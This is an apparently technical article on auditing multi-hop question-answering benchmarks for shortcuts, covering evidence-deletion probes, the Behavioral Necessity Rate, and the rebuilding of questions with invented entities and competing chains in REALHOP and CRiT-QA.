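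The paired collections show how much any model's score depends on knowing the real names, including models built after the questions were written. A deletion filter can't show this because it leaves only the questions that certain models failed. The paired method also deletes no questions, so it doesn't skew the set toward obscure facts or wrong reference answers.

The knowledge advantage persisted when the models had to search for the documents themselves. With a single search, it grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between searching and reasoning, it was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller than in the closed-book test. The search system also found fewer of the right documents in the renamed collection, so a low score there can result from poor retrieval of unfamiliar names as well as from the model no longer being able to use memorized facts.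 The renamed collection may still be the more realistic test for a company whose files are full of names that no model has seen.

The main drawback is that the documents are artificial. SynthWorlds writes its text from a database of facts, so it has a record of where each name occurs. A benchmark builder who replaces the names in an existing archive has to find every mention, including nicknames, abbreviations and names derived from other names, because a missed one could reveal who is who. Distinctive descriptions are also a risk, since a model may recognize the designer of a famous opera house in Sydney under any name.

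Renaming also leaves every shortcut through the documents in place. If document B is the only text that mentions a birthplace, it is still the only one after Ingrid Moe's name is changed.

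## Testing with part of the source

A closed-book test withholds every document, so it can't detect a question that needs only one of them. A builder can find such questions by withholding part of the gold evidence and supplying the rest. If a solver answers "Tromsø" when given document B but not document A, it didn't need to find out who designed the Halden footbridge.

The solver often finds the answer just by matching the type of answer the question asks for, as in the earlier case where only one of the supplied texts mentions a birthplace. Adding pages about other engineers usually removes this shortcut.

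Extra birthplaces don't help if the second fact identifies the answer by itself. Suppose the teacher had written "In which Arctic port was the designer of the Halden footbridge born?" The other pages may mention engineers born in Oslo, Bergen and Stavanger, but Tromsø would still be the only Arctic port mentioned. The builder would have to add someone born in another Arctic port, such as Hammerfest, or remove "Arctic" from the question.

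### HotpotQA with a paragraph missing

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) showed how common such shortcuts were in HotpotQA. In one of the dataset's standard settings, each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two are gold evidence and eight are distractors, which cover similar subjects but don't help answer the question. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, the bonobo, and it gives the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", so a solver can answer without using the paragraph about the reserve.

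Min and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to read each paragraph separately and estimate whether it contained an answer. Their program kept the answer from the paragraph rated most likely to contain one. Although this solver could not combine information from different paragraphs, it reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system they listed. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.) When they cut each question to five words, as in "What is the former name", the solver still scored 52.1.

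People could also answer questions with part of the source missing. Graduate students who saw the paragraph with the answer and the eight distractors, but not the other gold paragraph, scored 82.1 on 200 bridge questions. A different group with all ten paragraphs scored 87.4.

Min and colleagues also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question needs | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27 |
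| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35 |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26 |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one hop | 8 |
| Excluded for a wrong or ambiguous answer | 4 |

Better distractors could repair the 35 questions like the bonobo one, but not the 26 with a redundant condition. One of the 26 asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had one founder, so the description isn't needed to answer the question.

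If 27% of bridge questions need both paragraphs, withholding one should have lowered the students' score by more than 20 points, but it fell by only 5. They probably guessed well among two or three plausible candidates, or already knew some of the answers. So a high score with part of the evidence doesn't prove that the remaining text establishes the answers.

Choosing better distractors is difficult. Min and colleagues took 50 similar paragraphs for each question and used the eight that their single-paragraph solver ranked highest. The solver's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, and to 40.7 when the distractors also had to describe the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs. After retraining on distractors chosen in these ways, it recovered to 60.1 and 58.4, respectively. Much of the drop had come from the distractors being unfamiliar, so a lower score after swapping distractors doesn't show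 that the shortcut is gone.

*CRiT-QA* (2026) tries to make distractors harder by combining counterfactual facts with misleading passages, which it calls distractor traps. It reports that models' scores fall further as the chains get longer. Longer chains also come with more traps, so this result doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the extra hops and how much to the extra traps.

### The disconnected-reasoning probe

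When a solver that reads one paragraph at a time succeeds, this shows that a shortcut exists, but not whether other solvers use it. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, developed a test for any solver that reads a fixed set of texts. They define disconnected reasoning as reaching the answer by combining results from separate parts of the evidence, where no part contains all the evidence. In their example, the question asks which country gained independence when the Cold War began. A solver can pick India without finding out when the Cold War began, because only one passage mentions a country's independence and its date.

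Their test, the DiRe probe, works as follows:

1. Give the solver the question, all the gold evidence and the distractors, and score its answer.
2. Split the gold evidence into two parts, X and Y, neither of them empty.
3. Run the solver on everything except Y, and separately on everything except X. Record each answer and the solver's confidence in it.
4. Keep the more confident answer and score it against the reference answer.
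5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every possible split, and keep the best score.
6. Take the lower of this score and the score from step 1. This is the part of the solver's result that disconnected reasoning can explain.

The footbridge question has only one split. The solver might answer "Halden" with 20% confidence when given document A and the distractors, and "Tromsø" with 70% confidence when given document B and the distractors. The probe keeps the more confident answer, "Tromsø", which is correct, so disconnected reasoning is enough to answer the question. If the distractors contain five more birthplaces, the solver may choose "Bergen" instead, and the question passes the test.

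A question with n pieces of gold evidence has 2^(n−1) − 1 splits, so three pieces give three splits and four pieces give seven. The probe has to try every split because a solver may connect two facts of a three-hop question and skip the third.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet, a language model from 2019, on HotpotQA. XLNet's answer F1 was 71.9, of which disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points. A much simpler neural network from 2018 had about the same number of points that disconnected reasoning couldn't account for, so most of the apparent progress between the two came from better shortcuts. To check the method, they also tested a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored nearly the same on the probe as on the ordinary test.

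A benchmark builder needs a slightly different number, the highest score that any solver can get by disconnected reasoning. To estimate it, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the split evidence itself, and it scored 59.8 on HotpotQA. A year later, the MuSiQue paper reported 68.8 on HotpotQA with another solver. A probe score is therefore a lower limit on what disconnected reasoning can achieve, and a better solver may raise it.

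The probe also counts the use of memory as disconnected reasoning. In the earlier question about Jørn Utzon's first boat, a solver that receives only the document about the boat can supply the link from memory. The probe underestimates this solver's reasoning, because the solver did connect two facts. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Rejecting the question is still right for a benchmark that should require both documents.

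### MuSiQue's construction and filters

MuSiQue grew out of the same research. Trivedi and colleagues built it to prevent disconnected reasoning by testing each link before anyone wrote a multi-hop question.

They started with single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia. They dropped any question on which none of five trained models got even one word of the answer, since the label was probably wrong. They also dropped questions whose answer was missing from the text and those with very short or very long texts.

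Next, they looked for pairs in which the first answer is a named entity that the second question mentions. To check that both mentions referred to the same entity, they compared entity types, the top Wikipedia search results and the output of a model that links names to Wikipedia pages. Workers later checked these matches and rejected about 8% of them.

The third and main filter first ran Longformer, a model for long texts, on each first question without any accompanying text, and kept the question if the average F1 was below 50. It then ran Longformer on each second question with the linking name masked, as in "Where was [blank] born?", along with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. It kept a second question if the average F1 was at most 25, or at most 75 when Longformer did not reliably find the right paragraph.

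About 75% of the first questions passed, but only 26.5% of the second questions did. The solver did too well on the other 73.5% without the name that was supposed to link the two steps. Joining sound single-hop questions without this test is therefore likely to produce many shortcuts, although the rate will vary with the solver and the distractors.

The pipeline also doesn't fully enforce the formal definition, which requires a model to fail at every step when given no text. The pipeline tested this only for steps that lead to another step, so a famous fact at the end of a chain can get through if the model doesn't recognize it with the name masked.

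The fourth step combined the surviving pairs into longer structures with up to four hops. Some are simple chains, while others join two separate lookups. One question asks when the first establishment that "McDonaldization" is named after opened in the country where Horndean is located. The solver has to identify both McDonald's and England before finding the date, 1974.

Trivedi and colleagues then divided the set so that training questions share no single-hop question, answer or paragraph with test questions. They gave each question 20 paragraphs, with distractors drawn from the gold paragraphs of other questions. Workers then phrased the questions. Finally, the researchers made an unanswerable version of each question by removing the answer to one hop.

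Trivedi and colleagues measured what these steps contributed by rebuilding the dataset with one of them removed or changed. The table gives the answer F1 of two solvers, one that reads a single selected paragraph and one that reads all 20.

| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | All paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pipeline | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| No filter for disconnected pairs | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Random division into training and test questions | 85.1 | 87.3 |
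| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |

Reading the other 19 paragraphs raised the score by 1.4 points without the filter and by 10.3 points with it. This wider gap is better evidence of the filter's effect than the fall in either score, since bad questions would lower both. The wording may also account for part of the change, because a language model phrased the unfiltered questions and people phrased the filtered ones.

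The random division shows how much a solver can gain from seeing related questions in training. This still matters because researchers continue to train on MuSiQue. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains models on some of MuSiQue's questions and tests them on all 2,417 answerable development questions. It excludes 22 training questions that match a development question or one of its parts. These matches show that MuSiQue's training and development questions aren't quite completely separated.

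The source of the distractors most clearly affected how well a model could find the evidence. When the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, a model given the paragraphs but not the question identified the gold ones with an F1 of 66.4. When they came from other questions' gold paragraphs, its F1 was zero. Adding more distractors was less effective than changing their source. With distractors from other questions, the one-paragraph solver scored 28.0 with ten paragraphs in total and 32.0 with 20.

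The results by number of hops suggest that some shortcuts remained. A solver that worked through the steps one by one scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop, roughly what one would expect if each step can fail. The solver that read everything at once scored around 42 at every length. It beat the step-by-step solver on four-hop questions, which is what we would expect from the earlier arithmetic if it were skipping to the last hop.

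Trivedi and colleagues also repeated the filter on the finished validation questions, using models trained on the finished training set. This time it would have kept 79% of the second questions, up from 26.5% originally, but about a fifth would still have failed. The filtering models date from around 2020. The next section describes a 2026 audit that deletes evidence from MuSiQue and tests current solvers.

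### What to compare a probe score with

The MuSiQue paper ran the DiRe probe on three datasets and had the same workers answer questions from each:

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| DiRe probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People with all paragraphs | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

Disconnected reasoning scores far lower on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but the type of solver used for the probe also scores lower on MuSiQue when given all the evidence (47.3, compared with 79.5). The probe score is 80% of the full-evidence score on both datasets, so MuSiQue looks no better by this measure.

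Dividing by the human score instead gives 76% for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 48% for MuSiQue. This ratio is more informative for a benchmark builder because it compares the score reachable through shortcuts with a competent reader's score. If the divisor is the score of a solver that can't do the connected reasoning, the ratio will be high even on questions that require it.

### MultiHop-RAG and CRUMQs

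*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the DiRe probe to Tang and Yang's MultiHop-RAG and to its own questions, called CRUMQs, and compares the two using ratios of this kind. A language model wrote the CRUMQs so that they can't be fully answered from a given collection, but for this test the solvers (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models) also received the outside articles that contain the missing facts.

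Liu and colleagues define cheatability as a solver's F1 on the probe divided by its F1 with all the evidence. The highest value was 96.7% for MultiHop-RAG and 23.6% for CRUMQs. They describe these values as percentages of queries that solvers can answer by disconnected reasoning, but a ratio of average scores isn't a proportion of questions. A solver that scores 10 with all the evidence and 9 with part of it has a ratio of 90%, even though it fails on nearly every question.

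The abstract gives a reduction in cheatability of up to 81.0%. Going from 96.7% to 23.6% is a reduction of 75.6%, so the 81.0% figure must come from a different pair of results.

The full-evidence scores also complicate the comparison, because the best answer score was 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG but only 31.9 on CRUMQs. If the highest ratios belonged to the best solvers, the probe scores would be about 82 and 8. Connecting the evidence would then add about 24 points on CRUMQs, but the solver would still fall 68 points short of a perfect score with every relevant text available.

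Some of those losses may come from hard questions, and others from wrong reference answers or from long ones, since F1 penalizes correct answers that are worded differently. The ratio can't distinguish between these causes because it reflects only the points that solvers win. A set with many wrong reference answers could still have a low ratio if its other questions were good. The low figure for CRUMQs is encouraging evidence against shortcuts, but it isn't evidence that the questions are valid.

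Guessing can inflate the 96.7% figure for MultiHop-RAG, because many of the answers are "yes" or "no" and the probe keeps the best result over all splits. On a yes/no question, a solver that guessed at random, separately on each split, would be right at least once 50% of the time with two pieces of evidence, 88% with three and 99% with four. Real solvers tend to repeat the same guess, so the actual effect is smaller, but the figure still doesn't show that one article establishes nearly every answer. It does show that a good score on MultiHop-RAG is little evidence that a solver can connect articles.

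### Asking whether one passage is enough

Running a solver on every split takes a lot of compute for long questions, and the probe needs confidence scores that a chat model doesn't return by default. Many pipelines instead use a model to judge whether the question needs all of its evidence. When filtering their questions, Liu and colleagues have a model rate "context necessity" from 0 to 2, and they accept a rating of 1.

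*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* uses a stricter version, described earlier, that checks one passage at a time. The checker doesn't see the reference answer. It is told to list each required fact, confirm that the passage states every relationship in the question, and reply "no" if in doubt.

This check works well when one document establishes the answer. If document B also names Moe as the bridge's designer, the checker should find both relationships and reject the question. If document B gives only her birthplace, the checker should reply "no", because nothing in it connects Moe to the bridge. The question then passes, even if a solver could guess "Tromsø" because it is the only birthplace mentioned.

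The check therefore tests whether the text supports the answer (conceptual necessity). The DiRe probe tests whether a solver can get the answer even without that support (behavioral necessity). TRIAD's Champions League question passed the check because a passage about one season doesn't state the other season's format, although a solver can guess it.

The instruction to reply "no" if in doubt makes this worse, because here "no" means that the question stays. In TRIAD's first check, which covers all the passages together, a doubtful question instead counts as not multi-hop. But that check also forbids guessing and outside knowledge, so it is poorly suited to finding shortcuts that rely on either.

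In a manual review of 100 accepted questions from each collection, 91% of those based on HotpotQA's documents and 85% of those based on MuSiQue's were multi-hop. The other 9% and 15% had passed two checks designed to reject them. The share of questions with a usable shortcut may be higher, because the reviewers considered whether all the passages were required, not whether a solver could guess the answer.

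A builder can close part of this gap with little effort by running a solver on one gold document at a time, along with realistic distractors. The prompt should require a best guess, since the test can miss a shortcut if the solver is allowed to abstain. If the solver gives the reference answer without document A, a closed-book run helps show whether it used document B or its memory. Yes-or-no questions need to be tested in several wordings, because otherwise a single lucky guess would remove a good question.

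## Testing with the source altered

Withholding evidence shows which questions a solver can answer without it. To repair those questions, a builder has to change the texts, for example by renaming people and places or adding passages that lead to wrong answers. Tao and colleagues do both in REALHOP. They also delete one piece of gold evidence at a time from both the original and the altered texts, which makes their study the most direct test so far of whether a correct answer depends on every intended fact.

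### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

The test uses questions that a solver answers correctly with the full context, meaning all the gold evidence and the distractors. The tester removes the evidence for one hop, leaves everything else in place and asks again. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is the average share of these deletions that make the solver fail:

BNR = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Hᵢ) Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ)

Here N is the number of questions the solver answered correctly with the full context, and Hᵢ is the number of pieces of gold evidence for question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the solver still answers question i correctly without piece h, and 0 otherwise.

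Suppose a solver answers three questions correctly with the full context, and the tester then makes eight deletions:

| Question | Pieces of evidence | Deletions that cause failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge question | 2 | 1 (document B) | 0.5 |
| Another two-hop question | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A four-hop question | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The BNR is (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 50%. Five of the eight deletions (62.5%) caused a failure, but the formula averages within each question first so that long chains don't count for more. If the solver had missed the four-hop question with the full context, that question would drop out and the BNR would be (0.5 + 0) / 2, or 25%.

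A solver's answer can also change after a deletion for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The prompt gets shorter, passages move, and a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Tao and colleagues therefore pair each deletion with a control that removes about the same amount of text from outside the gold evidence. For MuSiQue, the two amounts match to within five tokens or 5%, whichever is larger.

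On the original MuSiQue questions, about 97% of correct answers stayed correct after the control deletion, compared with about 75% after a gold paragraph was deleted. The general effect of deleting text therefore accounts for roughly 3 points of the BNR. The control deletion matches the gold paragraph in length but not in position, since it may remove words from several places.

### Five benchmarks with one fact missing

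Tao and colleagues audited three standard benchmarks and two adversarial ones, which contain added false reasoning chains to make shortcuts harder to use. FalseCoTQA adds these chains to MuSiQue questions, and the other adversarial set, from *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024), adds them to HotpotQA. The solvers were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, and the table gives their average results in percent.

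| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, one piece deleted | Accuracy, control | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 790 | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 300 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA | 300 | 63.8 | 36.3 | 59.9 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 300 | 87.8 | 44.8 | 86.4 | 48.9 |

On MuSiQue, the benchmark whose builders worked hardest to prevent shortcuts, correct answers stayed correct after nearly three quarters of the deletions. The three solvers' BNRs ranged from 25.2% to 28.9%.

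Shortcuts to the last hop can't explain a BNR as low as 27.4%. Of the 790 questions, 430 have two hops, 244 have three and 116 have four. A solver that always skipped to the last hop would fail only when the last paragraph was missing, so its BNR would be about 41%. If the questions answered correctly have a similar mix of lengths, the solvers must have still answered more than a quarter of them correctly without the paragraph that was supposed to contain the answer.

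The lower figures for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA don't show that these benchmarks are worse than MuSiQue. Each deletion removed a whole paragraph in MuSiQue, but only the marked sentences from one article in the other two, and the sentences left behind may repeat the fact or hint at it. Both datasets also contain many comparison questions, which a solver can answer correctly half the time by guessing.

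The solver and the deletion procedure also make a large difference. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave models five retrieved passages for each HotpotQA question and removed one whole passage, preferably a gold one that the model reported using. The accuracy of Qwen-3 8B fell from 58.5% to 28.5%, a loss of about half, and that of GPT-5.2 fell from 69% to 48%, a loss of about 30%. Both losses are much larger than the 16.6% in the audit, although the questions come from the same dataset. A BNR therefore depends on the benchmark, the solver and the deletion procedure, and a builder should report all three.

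Some benchmarks for long documents don't mark their gold evidence, so a tester can't delete it. For one of these, the multiple-choice benchmark LongBench v2, Tao and colleagues instead removed a random 20% of the text, three times for each question. Between 75% and 82% of correct answers survived all three deletions, compared with the roughly 51% expected if every question depended on a single place in the document. This suggests that many of the questions don't depend on any one passage, but random deletion can't show which hops a solver skipped.

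### Memory, leftover text and guesses

After a deletion, a solver may still answer correctly because it remembers the answer, finds it in the remaining text, or guesses. BNR counts all three as survival, although each needs a different fix.

The prompt affects how often solvers guess or rely on memory. Tao and colleagues told solvers to give only the answer and offered no way to decline. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), by contrast, reports that most models replied "Unanswerable" to MuSiQue questions when they had no documents, and that accuracy was near zero. A prompt that forces an answer shows less about how a cautious system would behave when evidence is missing.

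*SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) found a survival rate between these extremes using MuSiQue's unanswerable versions, which lack the answer to one hop. Four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters still gave the original correct answer to 18% to 22% of the questions they had answered correctly before. These models are small and probably store fewer facts than the models in the REALHOP audit. The unanswerable versions may also contain less useful text than sources with only one paragraph deleted.

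BNR also counts every failure the same, whether the solver gives a wrong answer or says it doesn't know, so two solvers could have the same BNR and still differ widely in how often they do each. Zhang and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure. On their multi-hop questions with one key fact replaced, Qwen3.6-27B attempted an answer 41% of the time in its ordinary mode and 79% of the time when it reasoned at length first.

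If a model's answer stays the same when one gold passage is deleted, a builder can narrow down the cause by deleting all the gold passages at once. Jain and Vedam did this with Qwen-3 8B on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found both gold passages. On seven of them, deleting either passage alone left the answer unchanged, but deleting both made the model fail. One of the seven is about a series of books, and the articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* both help identify it.

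Jain and Vedam conclude that single deletions can understate how much a model depends on its evidence, which is true of the evidence as a whole. But in these seven cases either passage was enough without the other, so the questions didn't require this solver to connect the two. For a benchmark builder, a BNR of zero is therefore the right result. The double deletion also shows that the model wasn't answering from memory, because it would still have given a remembered answer with both passages removed.

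A low BNR can also be a false alarm when a collection repeats its facts, as *RARE* found in company filings. The solver can then follow both hops without document A by using another copy of the fact, so a tester has to delete every copy before relying on a low BNR.

### How REALHOP rebuilds a question

Suppose the original question is "Where was the designer of the Sydney Opera House born?" A solver may remember the answer, so REALHOP first invents a counterpart for every entity in the reasoning path. The question becomes "Where was the designer of the Corvane Concert Hall born?", and the new facts are that Anton Reve designed the hall and was born in Lindmoor. The relations and the number of hops stay the same. Unlike SynthWorlds, which renames the entities in a whole collection, REALHOP leaves the original passages in the context as background.

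The pipeline then splits at least half of the hops, always including the last, into two or more premises. In place of a sentence that names Reve as the designer, the context might contain these two:

- The Corvane Concert Hall is project 14 in the city's building register.
- The register names Anton Reve as the designer of project 14.

Neither premise alone identifies the designer. The question has the same number of hops because both premises belong to the same step.

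So far, Lindmoor could be the only birthplace the text gives for anyone connected with a concert hall. The pipeline therefore adds complete competing chains, which follow a similar path to a different answer. For the step about the designer, one chain could state that Paul Hessel inspected the Corvane Concert Hall and was born in Karsted. A solver that looks for a person linked to the hall and then for that person's birthplace now finds two candidates, and has to distinguish designing from inspecting to identify the right one.

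REALHOP uses two kinds of competing chain. A strict chain differs from the question only at the step it is meant to protect, as in the example, and must lead to a complete wrong answer. A flexible chain may go wrong at a later step instead, and the checks may leave only fragments of it. The pipeline generates two strict chains for every hop and requires at least one to pass the checks.

A model writes the new facts as full sentences. It puts the correct ones in the passages that held the original evidence and spreads the competing ones over other suitable passages. Programs then check that every planned fact appears, that the original text hasn't changed, and that the recorded position of each fact is right. A model reviews the names and relations and looks for a second correct answer. The pipeline can remove faulty competing chains in at most two rounds, and it drops any question left without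 the chains it needs.

Tao and colleagues then freeze the dataset before beginning the deletion tests, so no deletion result influenced which questions stayed in REALHOP. WebDetective, described earlier, keeps a question only if a model fails whenever one piece of evidence is missing, which would guarantee a high BNR for that model. This kind of selection can't explain REALHOP's scores.

### Results on 790 pairs

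Tao and colleagues rebuilt all 790 MuSiQue questions from the audit and tested the same three solvers on them. Mean BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full context fell from 86–89% to 68.5–83.5%, so the solvers could still answer most of the questions.

BNR counts only questions that a solver answers correctly with the full context, so the original and rebuilt sets' BNRs cover somewhat different groups of questions. Tao and colleagues checked whether this mattered by comparing only the pairs in which a solver answered both versions correctly (482 to 599 pairs, depending on the solver). The increase was almost the same, 67 to 70 points.

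The controls also rule out fragility as the main explanation. On the rebuilt questions, deleting background text left 90% to 93% of correct answers still correct, while deleting gold evidence left about 6%. Deleting background text caused a larger loss here than on the original questions, so a few points of the 94.4% loss may reflect the effect of deleting any text.

Of the wrong answers that solvers gave to rebuilt questions with the full context, between 64% and 70% exactly matched the end of a planned competing chain. This suggests that the chains worked as intended, but it could also mean that some of the competing answers are right. That would raise the BNR, because a solver without the gold evidence would give the other valid answer and the test would record a failure. Reviewers therefore have to read the competing chains. In a sample of 100 rebuilt questions, they accepted 98 and rejected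 two because a pronoun referred to the wrong thing, not because of the competing sentences.

Two further tests had similar results but are weaker evidence. The questions in FRAMES come with links to Wikipedia articles but without marked hops, so a model had to infer the reasoning path. For 81 of these questions, the BNR rose from about 7% to about 89%. The starting figure is not very informative, because deleting short quotations from the original articles could leave the same fact elsewhere.

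For LongBench v2, Tao and colleagues wrote 216 new questions with invented facts and hid the evidence in long documents. The three solvers had BNRs between 96.5% and 98.1%, but they answered only 27% to 41% of the questions correctly with the full text, so each BNR is based on at most 89 questions. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% of this set correctly, but Tao and colleagues didn't measure its BNR.

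### What each change contributes

A smaller experiment added the changes in stages. Tao and colleagues drew 80 questions from the MuSiQue set and removed seven with defects. One asked what county Bancroft's county borders, though it borders several, and another asked which mountain is visible from Portland. They checked only questions that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, so others may also have defects. The table shows average results in percent for the remaining 73.

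| Version of the questions | Accuracy, six older models | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, three current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Rewritten gold facts only | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| With flexible competing chains | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| With strict competing chains | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| With both kinds | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Rewriting the gold facts more than doubled the BNR. The rewriting should remove most answers that came from memory, but it both introduces new names and splits premises, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

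About 42% of the deletions still had no effect at this stage. Since the solvers could no longer answer from memory, they must have found or guessed the answer from the remaining text, probably because only one candidate fitted the question. Adding either kind of competing chain cut the share of deletions with no effect to about 14%. With 73 questions, the difference between 85.2% and 86.8% is too small to show which kind works better. Using both helps a little more and makes the questions noticeably harder.

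The experiment suggests that renaming is worthwhile for a builder who starts with questions from a teacher model, but that it won't be enough. The footbridge question, for example, also needs a second person with a different connection to the bridge and their own birthplace.

### Why a lower score doesn't prove a better question

The fall in accuracy after the text is changed, which builders of adversarial datasets usually report, isn't a good measure of validity. When Tao and colleagues rewrote the gold facts, the current models' accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, but their BNR rose by 34.6 (see the table), so someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the rewriting had almost no effect.

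Altering the source can also make questions harder without making them require more hops. Suppose a solver answers 90 of 100 questions correctly by reading only the last paragraph, and the builder garbles that paragraph in 30 of those 90. Accuracy falls to 60%, but the solver still gets every correct answer from the last paragraph alone. Contradictory text, a second valid answer, or a rewritten sentence that no longer supports the reference answer would also lower accuracy.

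How far a score falls also depends on the solver. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) added documents to HotpotQA containing wrong answers that a word-matching solver could pick, while keeping the original answer valid. These documents lowered the scores of the models of the time. When Bhuiya and colleagues repeated the test with three larger language models from 2023, scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Llama-2-13B's F1, for example, rose from 50.3 to 51.7. But the same model often reached the right answer without one of the gold paragraphs, so its stable score didn't mean that it was following every hop.

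Bhuiya and colleagues therefore wrote complete false chains, the approach that REALHOP later extended. One HotpotQA question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The added paragraphs describe a different arena, with 4,500 seats, where the team supposedly had its *playoff* games. GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 on questions altered this way, and GPT-4 lost 14 points when each question had four false paragraphs.

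The solvers in the 2026 audit answered 87.8% of a sample of these questions correctly with the false chains present. The BNR was 48.9%, well above HotpotQA's 16.6%, which suggests that the false chains still make the evidence more important to models they no longer mislead. The two samples contain different questions, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what the chains add. Judged only by accuracy, the usual measure, the chains might now look ineffective, as Jiang and Bansal's documents did in 2024.

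### CRiT-QA's counterfactual chains

Like REALHOP, *CRiT-QA* combines invented facts with false chains, and it also starts from MuSiQue. A model turns each question's decomposition into triples, replaces the object of every triple with an invented one, and rewrites the gold paragraphs to match. For each hop in the question, it then adds a false chain that leaves the correct chain at that hop.

CRiT-QA, by contrast, keeps the original question. In the opera house example, the question would still mention the Sydney Opera House, but the text would credit an invented architect. This usefully catches solvers that answer from memory, but a solver that knows the real designer has to accept a text it has reason to think is false. The score therefore depends on both the ability to connect facts and the willingness to set knowledge aside, even though the prompt tells the solver to use only the context.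 REALHOP avoids this conflict because its questions are about things that don't exist.

CRiT-QA also alters the source in stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the reference answer exactly on 59.1% of questions with the original gold paragraphs, 50.9% with the counterfactual ones, and 47.7% once the false chains were added. It scored zero without any text. The main results give 44.3% for the same model on the version with false chains, and the paper does not explain the difference.

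The zero shows that the new answers can't come from memory. The other two drops are harder to interpret. The first could come from conflict with memory, unfamiliar names or mistakes in the rewriting. The second could reflect better tests of each hop or ambiguous false chains. CRiT-QA reports no deletion test and no human review of its questions, so its results don't show how many hops a solver needs. A builder could find out by deleting one rewritten paragraph at a time and calculating a BNR.

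CofCA, an earlier counterfactual benchmark, has a worse version of the same problem. GPT-4's exact-match score was 69.9 on datasets based on Wikipedia and 53.1 on CofCA. But CofCA rewrote the documents and then generated new questions from them, so this comparison changes both the text and the questions.

Replacing names without rewriting the text around them causes other faults. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) automatically swapped names in almost 100,000 single-hop training examples. One passage now says the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. All 200 examples in an audit passed the automatic checks, which test whether the new name is present and the old one is gone, but not whether the result makes sense. Such text may be acceptable for training, but a benchmark that contains it could penalize a solver for correctly questioning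 it.

### What a high BNR leaves open

The rebuilt questions are about invented people, and the sentences about them are inserted into passages about real ones. A paragraph on the Sydney Opera House might mention the Corvane Concert Hall. A solver that detects this can search only the inserted sentences. It still couldn't tell which chain is correct, because the competing chains are inserted too, but the evidence is easier to find than it would be in a company's own files. *CRiT-QA* acknowledges a similar risk, that a model might recognize the style of generated passages. *ChainCheck* (2026) raises the issue for tests of whether evidence is sufficient, where near-perfect scores can hide sensitivity to how the test was built.

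The deletions are also coarser than the construction, because in the MuSiQue version each one removes a whole paragraph with every premise in it. The tests therefore don't show that a solver needs both halves of a split fact. When premises are poorly separated, the pipeline records a warning but doesn't reject the question. A deleted paragraph may also contain part of a competing chain, which leaves the solver with fewer wrong answers to choose from. Having fewer wrong answers would tend to lower the BNR, so it doesn't explain the high result.

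Most of the figures come from one run with the full context and one with each deletion. An unsure solver may be right on one run and wrong on the next, whatever the tester removed. The controls show that this variation hardly affects the averages, but it makes the result for any one question unreliable. Builders who want to use deletion to reject individual questions should repeat each run several times.

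Finally, BNR records only whether the answer survives a deletion, which doesn't prove that the solver ignored the evidence when it was present. Lei and Liu found that evidence influenced a model even when deleting it left the answer unchanged. They deleted either a gold sentence or another sentence of exactly the same length from the same paragraph, and kept only the cases where neither deletion changed the answer. They then measured how much each deletion changed the scores that the model gave to every possible first word of its answer. Deleting the gold sentence changed the scores more in 83% of these cases, against 50% expected by chance.

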